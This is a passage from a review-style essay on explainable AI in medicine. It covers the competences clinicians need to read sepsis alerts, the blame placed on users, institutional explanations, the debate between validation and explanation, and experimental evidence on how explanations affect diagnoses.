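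In *Nurturing Knowledge*, Candiotto, Growiec and colleagues (2025) apply virtue epistemology to explainable AI. Their cases come from social science, neuroscience, medicine and the humanities. They argue that different disciplines need fundamentally different types of explanation, and that people exercise intellectual character within a particular community of knowledge with its own practices and norms. For example, a level of checking that is conscientious in a pathology laboratory might cause reckless delay in an emergency department.

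Candiotto and colleagues also ask whether AI systems cultivate or undermine these virtues, which makes the makers partly responsible. If a nurse can accept an alert with one click but must type a justification to reject it, she will learn to accept alerts. Reijers (2026), in *Explainable AI as a Rhetorical Technology*, takes a similar approach to civic virtues, with predictive policing and credit scoring among his examples. On the virtue approach, then, good use requires good character, but users are not solely responsible for developing it. This approach is also the hardest of these ideas to test. Researchers can measure an ability in an afternoon and check a skill by changing the display, but they would have to observe ordinary shifts for months to find out whether nurses are conscientious.

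### What the reader of a sepsis alert needs

For the nurse who sees a risk of 0.25 and a table of contributions, these ideas come down to five competences.

She needs medical knowledge to judge whether the reasons fit the patient. She can see from the large share beside lactate where to look. If she knows that seizures raise lactate and that this patient had one an hour ago, she has grounds to doubt the estimate and ask for a repeat test.

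She needs enough statistics to judge how likely an alert is to be right on her ward. Suppose the alert sounds for 80% of patients who have sepsis (its sensitivity) and stays silent for 90% of those who don't (its specificity). On a general ward where 2% of patients have sepsis, 1,000 patients would set off 16 correct alerts and 98 false ones, so an alert would be right about 14% of the time. In an intensive care unit where 30% have sepsis, the same number of patients would set off 240 correct alerts and 70 false ones, so an alert would be right 77% of the time. The contributions displayed beside the alert could look the same in both places.

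She also has to know what the explanation method leaves out, though she does not need to know how to derive a Shapley value. Most of what she needs fits into three warnings: a feature's contribution is not a predicted change, a cause or a sign of accuracy. Design can replace this competence more easily than the others, because the maker can print the warnings or choose a better number.

A clinician needs to be aware of her own biases because an explanation that confirms her first impression will seem better than it is, and because at the end of a night shift, agreeing with the system takes less effort than objecting. She should also notice if she examines patients less closely than she did before the hospital installed the system.

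Finally, she must be ready to disagree with the system, and perhaps with a senior doctor who trusts it. This readiness helps patients only if she can use her other competences to judge when to disagree. If a system is right in 80% of cases, overriding ten pieces of its advice at random would introduce about eight errors and correct only two.

### How the list compares with published frameworks

Two frameworks from 2026 cover many of the same topics. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (Tzortzatou Nanopoulou, 2026) reviews documented failures and existing questionnaires, and names six kinds of literacy that the questionnaires lack: algorithmic literacy, bias awareness, understanding of data governance, critical appraisal of AI outputs, trust calibration and explainability interpretation. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou works for a foundation's digital health literacy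 hub, so she has a professional interest in the subject, but she presents the framework as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

Park, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Role-Differentiated AI Competencies and Curriculum Implications for Health Professions Education*, interviewed 13 experts in South Korea between 2022 and 2025: eight professors of medicine or dentistry, two practising dentists and three company executives. The paper separates the competences of users, developers and leaders. Users need to understand machine learning well enough to know where it fails, to question the data behind it, and to choose suitable tools and decide when to rely on them. They also need to behave professionally, which includes accepting responsibility for clinical decisions.

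| Competence | Sand and colleagues | Tzortzatou Nanopoulou | Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | Keep up one's skill at reading scans | Judge whether advice suits the situation | Some experts put it before AI training |
| Statistics | Report sensitivity and specificity | Interpret validation results | Set thresholds for relying on AI |
| What the explanation leaves out | Not listed | Explainability interpretation | For developers only |
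| One's own biases | Watch for over-reliance and lost skill | Trust calibration | Avoid over-reliance |
| Readiness to disagree | Question unreasonable outputs | Appraise outputs critically | Remain the final judge |

The frameworks cover least the competence that most directly concerns explanations. They mostly address AI outputs in general, and the experts whom Park and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether users need to study machine learning. One compared an algorithm to an engine, which a driver need not be able to build but should understand well enough to know when it might fail. The same expert added that a failing car shakes or slows down, but AI gives no such sign. Another said that doctors don't need to learn machine learning at all. A professor of prosthodontics (the branch of dentistry that deals with crowns and dentures) argued that students who neglect the basics of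 their field cannot tell whether an AI-generated design follows those basics.

The need for medical knowledge has the best empirical support, because the mammography studies measured how accurately radiologists read images, though not how well they used AI. For statistics and the limits of explanations, researchers have shown that people make mistakes, but not that instruction helps. In the study by Jin and colleagues, laypeople mistook feature attributions for causes. Sarpong and Commey found the same mistake in published research, so even technical training does not guarantee that people avoid it.

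Researchers have also documented over-reliance and loss of skill. All three frameworks include the assumption that knowing about one's biases reduces them. The case for readiness to disagree rests on expert opinion and philosophical argument, as does the idea that users need all these competences together. Researchers would need trials of training to find out whether people who acquire these competences make better decisions.

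Hospitals also have no good way to tell who is competent. According to Tzortzatou Nanopoulou, no validated test of AI health literacy exists. The leading questionnaire on digital health literacy dates from 2006 and asks people to rate their own ability to find and use health information online. A Dutch study found that these ratings did not predict performance on practical tasks. This is a serious problem for Sand and colleagues' proposal that residents (doctors in specialist training) who lack the six competences should not use AI unsupervised. Until someone develops a test, supervisors will have to observe residents at work.

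### Whether clinicians can meet these demands

Tzortzatou Nanopoulou expects clinicians to interpret validation statistics, recognise when a model is extrapolating beyond its training data, audit alerts for differences between demographic groups and check vendors' claims against published studies. The practical objection is that this is too much to expect, because nobody can do that between two patients. Sand and colleagues themselves warn against overburdening physicians.

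One reply is that nurses should do most of the learning before the shift. A nurse can learn once that the contributions are not causes and then apply that knowledge in seconds, as she does with drug interactions. This reply is convincing for stable facts about a system, but less so when the hospital runs a dozen systems and their makers update them every few months.

A more promising reply is to divide the work. Sand and colleagues leave open whether other professionals or mixed teams should take over some of the tasks, and Stuart's account gives a reason to divide them. He argues that a laboratory can have practical understanding of a system if at least some members have the necessary skills and at least some are responsible for having them. Similarly, a hospital could employ a statistician to evaluate the sepsis system while nurses focus on whether its advice fits their patients.

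For some tasks, the work has to be divided. Suppose an update reduces the share of septic patients the system catches from 80% to 70%. A nurse who sees 20 such patients a year should expect it to miss six instead of four. But without the update, it would still miss six or more in about one year in five by chance, so even an alert nurse could not tell the difference. A hospital with 1,000 septic patients should expect 300 misses instead of 200, an increase too large to plausibly be chance. Individual clinicians are therefore poorly placed to be responsible for monitoring accuracy, although they can help by reporting errors.

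The statistician cannot take over everything, because she is not at the bedside at three in the morning and does not know about the patient's seizure. Whoever is there still needs medical knowledge, a few warnings about the display and the willingness to object. This list is much shorter than the published frameworks suggest, and a hospital should expect most of it from its nurses anyway.

### Whether competence becomes a source of blame

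Once a profession has listed what a good user knows, investigators can search the list after every accident for something the user did not know. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this danger. Just as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a collision, the human operator protects the technology by absorbing the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent.

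The interviews by Park and colleagues suggest that the worry is realistic. One expert, listed as helping to develop medical AI but not as using it in clinical practice, wanted teachers to stress repeatedly that "any mistake or harm remains the physician's responsibility", since that is what holding a medical licence means. An orthodontist who both treats patients and helps develop AI similarly feared that dentists who let AI make the diagnosis would give away their professionalism.

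The case of a widely used commercial sepsis algorithm shows how easily attention can move from a product to its users. Wong and colleagues found that, at its standard alert settings, the algorithm raised many false alarms and still missed many sepsis cases. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou suggests that administrators may have been unable to check the vendor's claims, that clinicians may not have known how to weigh the alerts, and that safety committees seem to have approved the system without independent validation. She concedes that the evidence is not enough to tell whether any of these gaps contributed to the failure. Administrators who knew more might have refused to buy the system, but nurses would have been working with a poor one however much they knew.

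Defenders of the competence view can answer that asking radiologists to keep up their skills does not imply that they are to blame when the software fails. This distinction between a forward-looking duty and blame is sound, but it offers radiologists limited protection. People often assign blame by asking which duties someone neglected beforehand, so every new duty gives them another reason to blame the radiologist.

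The ordinary conditions of responsibility protect users better. As Stuart summarises them, people are responsible to the extent that they are aware of the consequences of their actions and have control over them. Someone who is negligent was not aware but should have been. The nurse is negligent only if she had a fair chance to find out. If she has a duty to be competent, then the maker must disclose what the system cannot do, and the hospital must give her training, time and the authority to overrule it. Sand and colleagues concentrate on physicians, but their idea of forward-looking responsibility could also apply to other users, and they regard design and professional duties as complementary.

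Relieving clinicians of these duties could also leave patients worse off. Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm propose that patients have a right to contest AI diagnoses, which would entitle them to information about the system's data, performance and role in their care. Sand and colleagues support the right but object that it leaves patients with most of the burden of understanding, though they are not experts and so not best placed to assess the system or its data. A patient may be too ill to ask about a doubtful sepsis estimate, and can challenge it only if someone explains it to him.

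How much blame a user deserves then depends on what went wrong. If the hospital never told the nurse that an update had changed the alert, she was not negligent in trusting it as before. She was partly to blame if the hospital told her, gave her time to learn what had changed and let her overrule the system, but she still accepted an estimate that plainly did not fit the patient.

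## The case for joint explanation, answerable institutions and validation

In the sepsis example, the maker knew how the model handled lactate, but only someone at the bedside could know that the patient had had a seizure an hour earlier. Neither could judge the estimate alone. Some researchers conclude that the system and the user have to work out an explanation together. Others want the institutions behind a system to give professionals good reasons to rely on it, and still others think that a system that has passed proper tests needs no explanation. All three positions reject the choice between improving what the system displays and improving the user's ability to interpret it, but each still requires somebody to be competent.

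### Explaining as joint work

In most AI explanations, designers decide what to explain, the system displays it and the user takes it in. Researchers who study explaining as a social practice object that people seldom explain things to each other this way. In a conversation, the explainer watches for signs that the listener is following, and the listener's questions change what needs explaining. They think tailoring the display to the user's profession doesn't solve this problem, because a profile written in advance can't show what the user has understood so far.

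Proponents of joint explanation borrow the idea of scaffolding from studies of adults who give children temporary help with tasks just beyond what they can do alone. At each moment t, an explainer needs a model of what the listener should understand, G(t), and an estimate of what she understands now, M(t). The explainer chooses the next remark to narrow the gap between them and revises both after the reply. M(t) is always a guess, since nobody can observe understanding directly. G(t) can also change. For example, a job seeker whom a system advises to take an unusual combination of courses may want a justification so that she can dispute the advice, or she may want to know what to do next, and what she wants may change as she learns more about the occupation.

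On the ward, a nurse might ask why the estimate is high, learn that lactate contributed most, and reply that the patient has just had a seizure. The system could then show him that the estimate would be 0.09 with a typical lactate. He would get this figure when he had a reason to want it, and the explanation would include the seizure because he mentioned it.

The evidence for this approach comes mainly from people working with people. The psychologists Clark and Krych found that pairs who could not monitor each other at all made eight times as many errors as pairs who could. Proponents admit that researchers know little about which signals reveal whether someone understands an explanation, and a system would have to read those signals too. Users also have to do more in a joint explanation than they do with a display. They have to notice what they don't understand and ask about it, which a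 nurse who sees nothing odd about the lactate won't do, and they have to volunteer facts the system lacks.

Räz and colleagues imagine such a dialogue in stroke care. Their fictional patient, Mr Smith, is 73 and takes medication to prevent blood clots. At 7.20 one morning he drops his spoon because his right arm has gone weak, and he reaches hospital at 8.40. A junior neurologist examines him and calls a junior neuroradiologist, whose scans show a blocked artery and a large area of brain tissue that treatment might still save. Senior colleagues join them, and the group decides to remove the clot mechanically instead of dissolving it with drugs, partly because of his medication. By 9.15 he is ready for the procedure. Afterwards, nurses, a physical therapist, cardiologists, social services and eventually his general practitioner share his care.

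These people need different explanations. In the first minutes a short phrase may be enough, because a longer explanation could delay treatment. Staff who look after Mr Smith later can use a fuller account. Current tools detect a bleed or a large blocked vessel, but they save the neuroradiologist no time, since she still has to check the smaller vessels and the circulation at the back of the brain. The system Räz and colleagues have in mind would pick out the relevant parts of the health record for the neurologist and, during the group's discussion, point out patient information that nobody had considered. They set three requirements of increasing difficulty: explanations that fit the context and the user, genuine dialogue, and genuine social capabilities. They think developers might meet the first fairly soon, but the other two perhaps only in the more distant future.

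The case is invented, so it can't show that dialogue improves care. Its timetable suggests that any conversation with a system would compete with the doctors' other work. Mr Smith is ready for the procedure only 35 minutes after he arrives, and the doctors spend that time examining, scanning and conferring. Somebody in the group also has to recognise when the system's contribution is true but irrelevant.

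### The doctor and the system as a pair

If a doctor and an AI system work jointly, it is less clear what a patient who trusts medical AI is trusting. Ferrario and Loi define trust in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* as reliance with little or no checking. In its best form, trust also rests on a justified belief that the trusted thing is reliable, and that belief must respond to its actual reliability. They illustrate the possibilities with four doctors.

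| | Checks little | Checks a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Justified belief that the system is reliable | A trained doctor who knows the system's error patterns | A careful doctor who considers it reliable only under supervision |
| No such belief | An enthusiast who likes the interface or has heard colleagues praise it | A sceptic who started work a few days ago and has never used it |

People often claim that explanations foster trust in AI. For users, this would be true only if explanations justified believing that a system is reliable and therefore checking it less. Ferrario and Loi think explanations do neither. Tests on many cases show how reliable a system is, whether or not anyone can explain its outputs. Developers may use explanations to find faults, but tests of the repaired model, not the explanations, justify relying on it. And a doctor who consults an explanation to decide whether an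 output is wrong is checking the system rather than trusting it.

Explanations have a more plausible role in the patient's trust in the doctor and system as a pair. Ferrario and Loi describe a dermatologist whose diagnosis of a skin lesion conflicts with the system's classification. She is tempted to dismiss the classification, but she knows that the system is on average more accurate than doctors with her experience. A heat map shows that the pixels most important to the classification lie far from the lesion. Her medical knowledge tells her that they are very unlikely to bear on the diagnosis, so she keeps her own. The explanation has not made the system more accurate, but it may have helped the pair avoid an error.

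From here Ferrario and Loi reach an apparent paradox, which one can reconstruct in five steps:

1. To trust something is to rely on it with little or no checking.
2. A patient who trusts an AI-assisted diagnosis relies on the doctor and the system together, so his trust is justified only if the pair is reliable.
3. Even a very accurate system is sometimes wrong, and the doctor can make the pair more reliable than the system only by catching some of its errors.
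4. To catch errors, the doctor has to check the system's outputs, which means that she doesn't trust it completely.
5. To trust AI in medicine, patients must therefore be able to trust doctors not to trust it completely.

There is no contradiction, because the patient trusts the pair and the doctor withholds full trust only from the system.

Step 3, however, requires the doctor to distrust the system in the right cases, and this gets harder as systems improve. Suppose a system gives yes-or-no advice and is right in 95 of 100 cases. A doctor who overrides it in ten of them corrects at most five errors and turns at least five right answers into wrong ones, so the pair does no better than the system alone. She can improve on it only by overriding it rarely and mostly when it is wrong.

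Experiments would have to show whether explanations help doctors do this, since Ferrario and Loi claim only that they could. They also suggest that patients might treat explainability as a stand-in for evidence about a particular doctor and system, because such evidence is hard to collect and hospitals are unlikely to publish it. But explainability is a poor stand-in unless explanations improve decisions, and in the invented example of 100 cases they made the user's decisions slightly worse. The dermatologist's case is also favourable, because the heat map supported what she already believed. If it had highlighted pixels far from the lesion, the system might have made a mistake, or the map might have been unfaithful. To protect the patient, the dermatologist needs to be able to diagnose skin cancer without the system and to know something about how the system and the map tend to fail.

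### Learning from disagreement

The dermatologist used the explanation to settle one case. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, focus more on what clinicians can learn for later cases. They argue that transparent systems let clinicians assess the reasons for a recommendation, much as they would with a colleague's opinion, and then keep or revise their own judgement.

In one of their examples, a doctor prefers one treatment and the system recommends another. She sees that the patient's ethnicity contributed to the recommendation, investigates, finds an association with a genetic disposition that she had overlooked, and changes her mind. Deferring to an opaque system would have helped this patient just as much, but she would have learned nothing she could use for the next one.

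With an opaque system, the same doctor faces a dilemma. If she overrules a system more accurate than she is, she knowingly chooses the option with the worse expected result. If she defers, she acts against her own conclusions without learning what is wrong with them, which Lim and colleagues regard as a possible loss of integrity. This second problem may be overstated. Doctors give up a hunch when a biopsy contradicts it, and nobody thinks less of them, although a biopsy, unlike an opaque system, shows them what was there.

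The point about learning is more persuasive. A nurse may suspect that a patient's heart is failing without being able to say why, and a system that points to a particular breathing pattern gives him something to look for next time. Lim and colleagues also mention cardiac arrest research in which an AI model linked treatment outcomes to creatinine, a substance in the blood that reflects kidney function. Researchers then included creatinine in a new score for deciding whom to treat with a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. But the researchers had time to investigate the link, and their success doesn't show that clinicians learn this way between patients.

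Lim and colleagues argue that the value of critical engagement is a reason to prefer transparent systems, but that an opaque system's greater accuracy can outweigh it. They accept a post hoc explanation only if it closely matches how the model works, and they leave open whether anyone can produce such explanations for the most powerful models.

Lim and colleagues also discuss an objection from Muralidharan and colleagues, who imagine a system that recommends palliative care instead of chemotherapy for a patient called Hal, largely because he likes badminton, a reason of little use to anyone. Lim and colleagues reply that designers should show how a reason bears on the recommendation and that doctors need training in using explanations. In the ethnicity example, too, the doctor benefited because she looked up the connection. A less competent reader might have accepted ethnicity as a sufficient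 reason or dismissed it as prejudice.

### Reasons to rely on a system in this hospital

Clinicians can't investigate every output, and much of what they need to know about a system is the same for all its outputs. Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, therefore propose institutional explanations, in which the organisations that design and deploy a system give a professional reasons to rely on it in her own setting. These explanations cover the designers' aims, how clinicians took part, how the designers measured accuracy, which patients the system is unsuitable for and how the institution will keep it reliable.

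Theunissen and Browning borrow an analogy from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. A consent form satisfies a surgical patient only because he already trusts medicine as an institution, with its long training, licensing boards and oversight by peers. In the same way, they argue, accuracy scores and heat maps mean little to a doctor who has no grounds for trusting the people who produced them.

Google developed a system to detect diabetic eye disease that was about 90% accurate on sharp, well-lit and centred images. In clinics, many photographs were blurred or dark, the system often could not read them, and it became a burden to the nurses who had to use it. Testing the system on site with those nurses could have exposed the problem, but better explanations of individual outputs would not have helped.

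Theunissen and Browning also reinterpret the pneumonia case. The model's low risk estimates for patients with asthma held only if those patients received their usual intensive care, but doctors read the estimates as assuming the same care for everyone. Theunissen and Browning argue that a list of the most important factors would not have corrected this misreading, because asthma was highly predictive and no single factor represented intensive care. The doctors needed to be told what treatment the predictions assumed. This is a good argument for stating assumptions, but it undervalues the list. An institution can state only the assumptions it has noticed, and a minus sign beside asthma is odd enough to prompt someone to ask why it is there.

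An institutional explanation can also go out of date. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many hospitals adopted an algorithm from the software company Epic to predict which patients would deteriorate, although nobody had tested it independently. Theunissen and Browning think this was defensible while hospitals knew little and had no better alternative. Eight months later, the virus, the patients and the treatments had changed but the algorithm had not, and they think hospitals should no longer have relied on it without independent tests. A similar problem arose outside AI with pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through a finger. Researchers had tested them mostly on white people, and a 2020 study found that they often overestimated oxygen levels in people with darker skin. Institutions should therefore tell clinicians when they will next audit a system and where its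 accuracy is still uncertain.

This proposal gives accuracy monitoring to organisations with enough data to do it, which no single nurse has. Professionals must still know a system's limits and explain them to patients. Theunissen and Browning describe a woman whose doctors had removed her cancer after a gruelling course of chemotherapy. They told her that a system predicted a much lower chance of recurrence with another round, and they pressed her to agree. She was weighing that prediction against the misery of more chemotherapy, but they could not say how the system's developers had trained it, which cancers it handled best or when anyone had last evaluated it.

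Somebody also has to check the institutional explanation. The maker supplies much of it and has a commercial interest in appearing trustworthy. Theunissen and Browning hope that such explanations will ease professionals' doubts, but some of those doubts are justified. An administrator who can't assess a vendor's account of its own testing is in much the same position as a nurse who finds a heat map persuasive but can't check it.

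### When passing the tests might be enough

Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, sets out two views on whether a thoroughly tested system's individual outputs must also be explained. On the Explanation View, a clinician is justified in using an opaque system's output in a medical decision only if she has access to a post hoc explanation that enables her to understand why the system produced it. On the Validation View, she is justified if the system has been validated to the safety and reliability standards that apply to drugs and medical devices.

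The Explanation View states a necessary condition and the Validation View a sufficient one, so they conflict in only one situation.

| Opaque system | Explanation View | Validation View |
|---|---|---|
| Validated and explained | Leaves the question open | Use is justified |
| Validated but not explained | Use is not justified | Use is justified |
| Explained but not validated | Leaves the question open | Leaves the question open |
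| Neither | Use is not justified | Leaves the question open |

Someone who holds the Validation View can still welcome explanations, and someone who holds the Explanation View can still insist on tests.

Defenders of the Validation View often compare AI with drugs. Doctors prescribe lithium and paracetamol because there is good evidence that they work, although nobody fully understands how. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI must be explainable and found no consensus and no trend over time. One reply it collected to the drug comparison is that trial results transfer less well for AI, since a model's accuracy can fall even in another hospital in the same city. This is a reason to validate systems locally and repeatedly, but a weak reason to explain each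 output, because an explanation can look sensible when the output is wrong.

### Whether approximate explanations are worth having

The Explanation View would be hard to defend if post hoc explanations didn't explain anything. Critics, including Babic and colleagues, who call these explanations "fool's gold", share Rudin's objection that they only approximate the model. They argue that such explanations therefore reassure users without improving their understanding.

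Holm replies that science relies on approximations too. The ideal gas law falsely treats molecules as taking up no space, but it helps people understand why heating a sealed container raises the pressure inside. A simplified model of an AI system might similarly help explain its outputs. However, physicists know roughly when the gas law becomes inaccurate, for example at very high pressures, while clinicians usually don't know when a post hoc explanation does. Holm accepts that explanation methods don't yet meet the standards of validated scientific models, but thinks it too early to assume that they won't.

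*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) concedes that these explanations do not reproduce a model's reasoning. It argues that they can still give users functional understanding, shown by the ability to predict how a system's output would change if its inputs did. It cites an experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations improved this ability, and some studies in which explanations improved decisions. A doctor who can predict a system's behaviour can better decide how much weight to give its output and describe her reasoning to a patient.

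This is a sensible standard because researchers can test it and an approximation can meet it, though not every explanation will. The +0.12 beside lactate misleads readers about how the sepsis estimate would change, whereas the redesigned display, also a post hoc explanation, shows this change directly. But critical engagement needs more than functional understanding. If a doctor is to learn from the system's use of ethnicity, the model must actually have used it, because she could learn something false from an approximation that only predicts the same outputs.

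Hatherley and colleagues also point out that people rely on human experts' explanations even though these often fail to match how the experts reached their judgements. The comparison offers less support for AI explanations than it seems to, because a doctor can question a colleague further and learn over the years when that colleague's reasons deserve attention. Human explanations can also be biased, but that doesn't show that adding an AI explanation will help.

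Hatherley and colleagues argue more convincingly that opacity is not a single problem with a single solution. Clinicians need to justify accepting an output, detect discrimination and resolve disagreements with the system, and one remedy may not serve all three purposes. Institutional explanations can make post hoc ones more meaningful by adding information about reliability, training data and known weaknesses. Designers can discourage over-reliance by showing several explanations instead of one, or by having users record their own judgement before they see the system's advice. Hatherley and colleagues want hospitals to introduce AI cautiously and reversibly and to give clinicians regular opportunities to build their skills. Although they defend post hoc explanations, they describe skilled users and effective oversight as vital.

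### What shared decisions require

Holm's main argument for explanations comes from evidence-based medicine, which combines research evidence with clinical expertise and the patient's values. Many medical decisions are also shared, meaning doctor and patient deliberate together using the same information. Holm borrows an example from Bjerring and Busch, in which an opaque system ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer, recommends removing both breasts and lists the side effects. Her doctor can tell her that the system is accurate, but not why this treatment is more likely to work than the alternatives. Holm thinks this is not enough for a shared decision. For other decisions, he allows that validation may sometimes be enough.

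Blackman and Veerapen argue that such demands exceed what medicine normally offers. Doctors diagnose some conditions only by ruling out the alternatives, and by one estimate up to two-thirds of patients receive no biomedical explanation for at least one symptom. Patients still consent to treatment, because they need to understand its likely benefits and harms more than how it works.

Blackman and Veerapen also argue that if a doctor has other grounds for choosing a treatment, she can explain those to the patient, and the opaque output is just one consideration. If she has no other grounds, they argue, she could not have assessed the system's explanation anyway. This argument leaves out doctors who can assess a reason once something draws their attention to it, like the one who had overlooked her patient's genetic disposition.

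Their point about benefits and harms weakens Holm's example. The woman most needs a comparison of how patients like her have fared after each operation, which studies of outcomes could provide without revealing anything about the model's calculations. She would need to know more about the ranking if it contained a value judgement. For instance, the developers might have ranked treatments by survival alone, while she would accept a slightly higher risk to avoid the operation.

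Blackman and Veerapen make a more original comparison. They think doctors can treat opaque outputs as they treat clinical practice guidelines. About half the recommendations in guidelines rest on expert opinion without direct evidence, yet doctors consult them and depart from them when a patient's circumstances require it. But a guideline is usually opaque only about its evidence. Anyone can read that a recommendation applies to, say, adults with healthy kidneys and see that it doesn't cover a patient on dialysis. An opaque output comes with no such conditions unless its maker supplies them.

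They also give a mathematical argument that explainability has a price. Let A be the set of all algorithms that could perform a task and E the subset that are explainable. Then

best performance in E ≤ best performance in A,

because every algorithm in E is also in A. Requiring explainability therefore can't raise the best possible performance and may lower it. This is true, but the two sides may be equal, and no developer searches all of A. Rudin's work on New York's electricity grid shows how readable models can help a team find better ones in practice. The inequality is also no objection to adding a post hoc explanation to a finished model, since this leaves the model's outputs unchanged.

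Blackman and Veerapen conclude that explainability is not necessary as long as a clinician makes the decision using all the information available. They are persuaded by the case against opaque systems that decide alone. They argue that explanations may not help, citing evidence that clinicians struggle to tell accurate AI predictions from inaccurate ones. If that evidence is right, it is also a problem for their own view, which depends heavily on clinicians to catch the errors of a system that gives no reasons.

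### Fitting a validated output to the patient

Validation shows how a system performs on groups of patients, but somebody has to decide whether the result applies to a particular patient. Blackman and Veerapen suggest that clinicians compare their patient with the people whose data the developers used. Suppose a system gives correct advice for 900 of 1,000 test patients, but for only 24 of the 40 who are on dialysis. It is 90% accurate overall and 60% accurate for dialysis patients. If the validation report gives the figure for dialysis patients, a doctor treating one of them only has to look it up.

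Her patient may also be 82, have epilepsy and take an unusual drug, and perhaps nobody in the test had all three characteristics. A validation report cannot cover every combination, so she needs medical knowledge to judge which differences matter, even if the system has passed every test. An explanation may help her by showing which inputs most affected the system's output.

The doctor also has to find out what the patient wants. Holm stresses that a treatment decision depends on values as well as predictions. His imaginary patient, Hannah, might reject the treatment with the best predicted result because it would stop her doing something she cares about greatly, or because her religion forbids it. Her doctor can learn this only by talking to her.

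## What clinicians do with explanations in experiments and practice

In interviews about a planned AI system for detecting cachexia, some clinicians wanted explanations because they might have to tell patients why the system flagged them when discussing treatment. Cachexia is a potentially fatal syndrome in which patients lose muscle and sometimes fat. Doctors can currently recognise cachexia caused by cancer only after symptoms appear. A European consortium is developing a deep neural network to detect it earlier in lung cancer patients, using scans that show both the body's structure and its uptake of sugar.

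The researchers spoke to 13 clinicians at hospitals in Austria, Italy and Germany between 2022 and 2024. Seven called an explanation essential and four called it nice to have. The researchers then showed them a SHAP display for an imaginary patient. It gave the five features that had weighed most in the alert, with percentages, and a much longer list in order of weight. Software takes these features from the scan by measuring muscles, fat and organs such as the pancreas.

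Ten of the clinicians said they could not use this display to judge whether the alert was valid. Two said they could, and both worked in nuclear medicine, the specialty that produces and reads such scans. Seven had said they were familiar with the features, but some of them knew little more than the names.

The display therefore suited specialists who rarely meet these patients rather than the oncologists and palliative care doctors who do. Nuclear medicine specialists could put the reasons in their reports, but one expected colleagues to read only the conclusion. The researchers also point out that the tool could shift the diagnosis from the treating doctors to nuclear medicine.

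These are clinicians' estimates of their own ability. Nobody tested whether the two confident ones could catch a false alert, and they might struggle too. An imaging specialist can probably tell when the software has measured a pancreas wrongly, but doctors cannot yet recognise early cachexia, so they have had no chance to learn which measurements point to it. The developers could have used only features that oncologists know well, such as body weight, but these may not reveal the disease early enough.

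### Experiments with right and wrong advice

Developers seldom find out how clinicians use their explanations. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) cites a review of 213 studies of AI in cardiology. Almost half of the studies did not evaluate their explanations, and only 11% used feedback from health professionals, which does not test how explanations affect their decisions.

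Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested clinicians with deliberately biased models in a study published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, they randomly assigned hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to receive AI predictions with explanations (226 clinicians) or without them (231). The clinicians read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and assessed whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

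The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that clinicians were right about 73% of the time without AI. According to Inside Precision Medicine's *Clinicians struggle to spot biases in AI diagnostic model despite explanatory data*, an unbiased model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 with them. A biased model lowered accuracy significantly, and Healthcare Dive reports that explanations did not significantly help. Explanations therefore did not dependably protect clinicians from the biased model's errors.

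Haas and colleagues describe an experiment with radiologists that had similarly mixed results. Radiologists who saw heat maps made more accurate diagnoses than those who saw only the system's output, but they overruled the system less often when it was wrong. Agreeing more often with a system that is usually right can produce both results.

Some results are clearly positive. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions with AI predictions alone and with predictions plus explanations. Explanations raised their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, from 79.9% to 82.7%, a difference unlikely to arise by chance. Of the 76, 34 improved, 20 did worse and 22 did not change. The study is good evidence for the design view because the participants were trained specialists and the explanations were meant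 to resemble a dermatologist's own. But we cannot tell from balanced accuracy whether the dermatologists became better at rejecting wrong advice or only accepted right advice more often.

Heat maps added little to the accuracy of a group of neurosurgeons. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with an AI prediction, and finally with a heat map as well. Their accuracy was 82.5%, 87.7% and 88.5%. If every surgeon read every scan, the prediction added about 45 correct readings out of 875, and the heat map added about seven more, which could be due to chance. Because the heat map came last, its gain would also include any benefit from looking at the scans again. The study was one of only eight, or 15.7% of those assessed, that the review rated as having a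 low risk of bias.

Clinicians can also value explanations that hardly affect their diagnoses. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, participants tried to recognise genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. They chose a diagnosis unaided, then again with AI support. One group saw the system's predictions and probabilities, and the other also saw heat maps and a relevance score for each region of the face. Participants found the support useful, especially when it agreed with their own reasoning, but it had a limited effect on their performance.

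AI support can affect how often clinicians recommend further tests, as well as their accuracy. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* compares AI support with the Centor score, a simple checklist for judging whether a sore throat is bacterial. With the checklist, participants recommended a confirmatory test in 30% of negative cases on average. With an AI prediction and its feature contributions, they did so in 51%, and with the prediction and figures on the AI's performance, in 45%. These rates did not differ significantly between the kinds of AI support. Further tests take time and money, although they may also catch an infection that the system missed. Because the comparison was with a checklist, the improved accuracy in the title could be due as much to the predictions as to the explanations.

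*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, found 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. This count gives a study of ten doctors the same weight as a study of several hundred, and a small study can easily miss a real effect. But the results rule out the simple claim that adding an explanation improves clinicians' decisions.

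The melanoma result shows that explanations can help specialists, but the newer studies do not overturn what Jabbour and colleagues found about biased models. The radiologists' results show that clinicians can become more accurate on average while catching fewer of the system's errors.

### Prescriptions without an answer key

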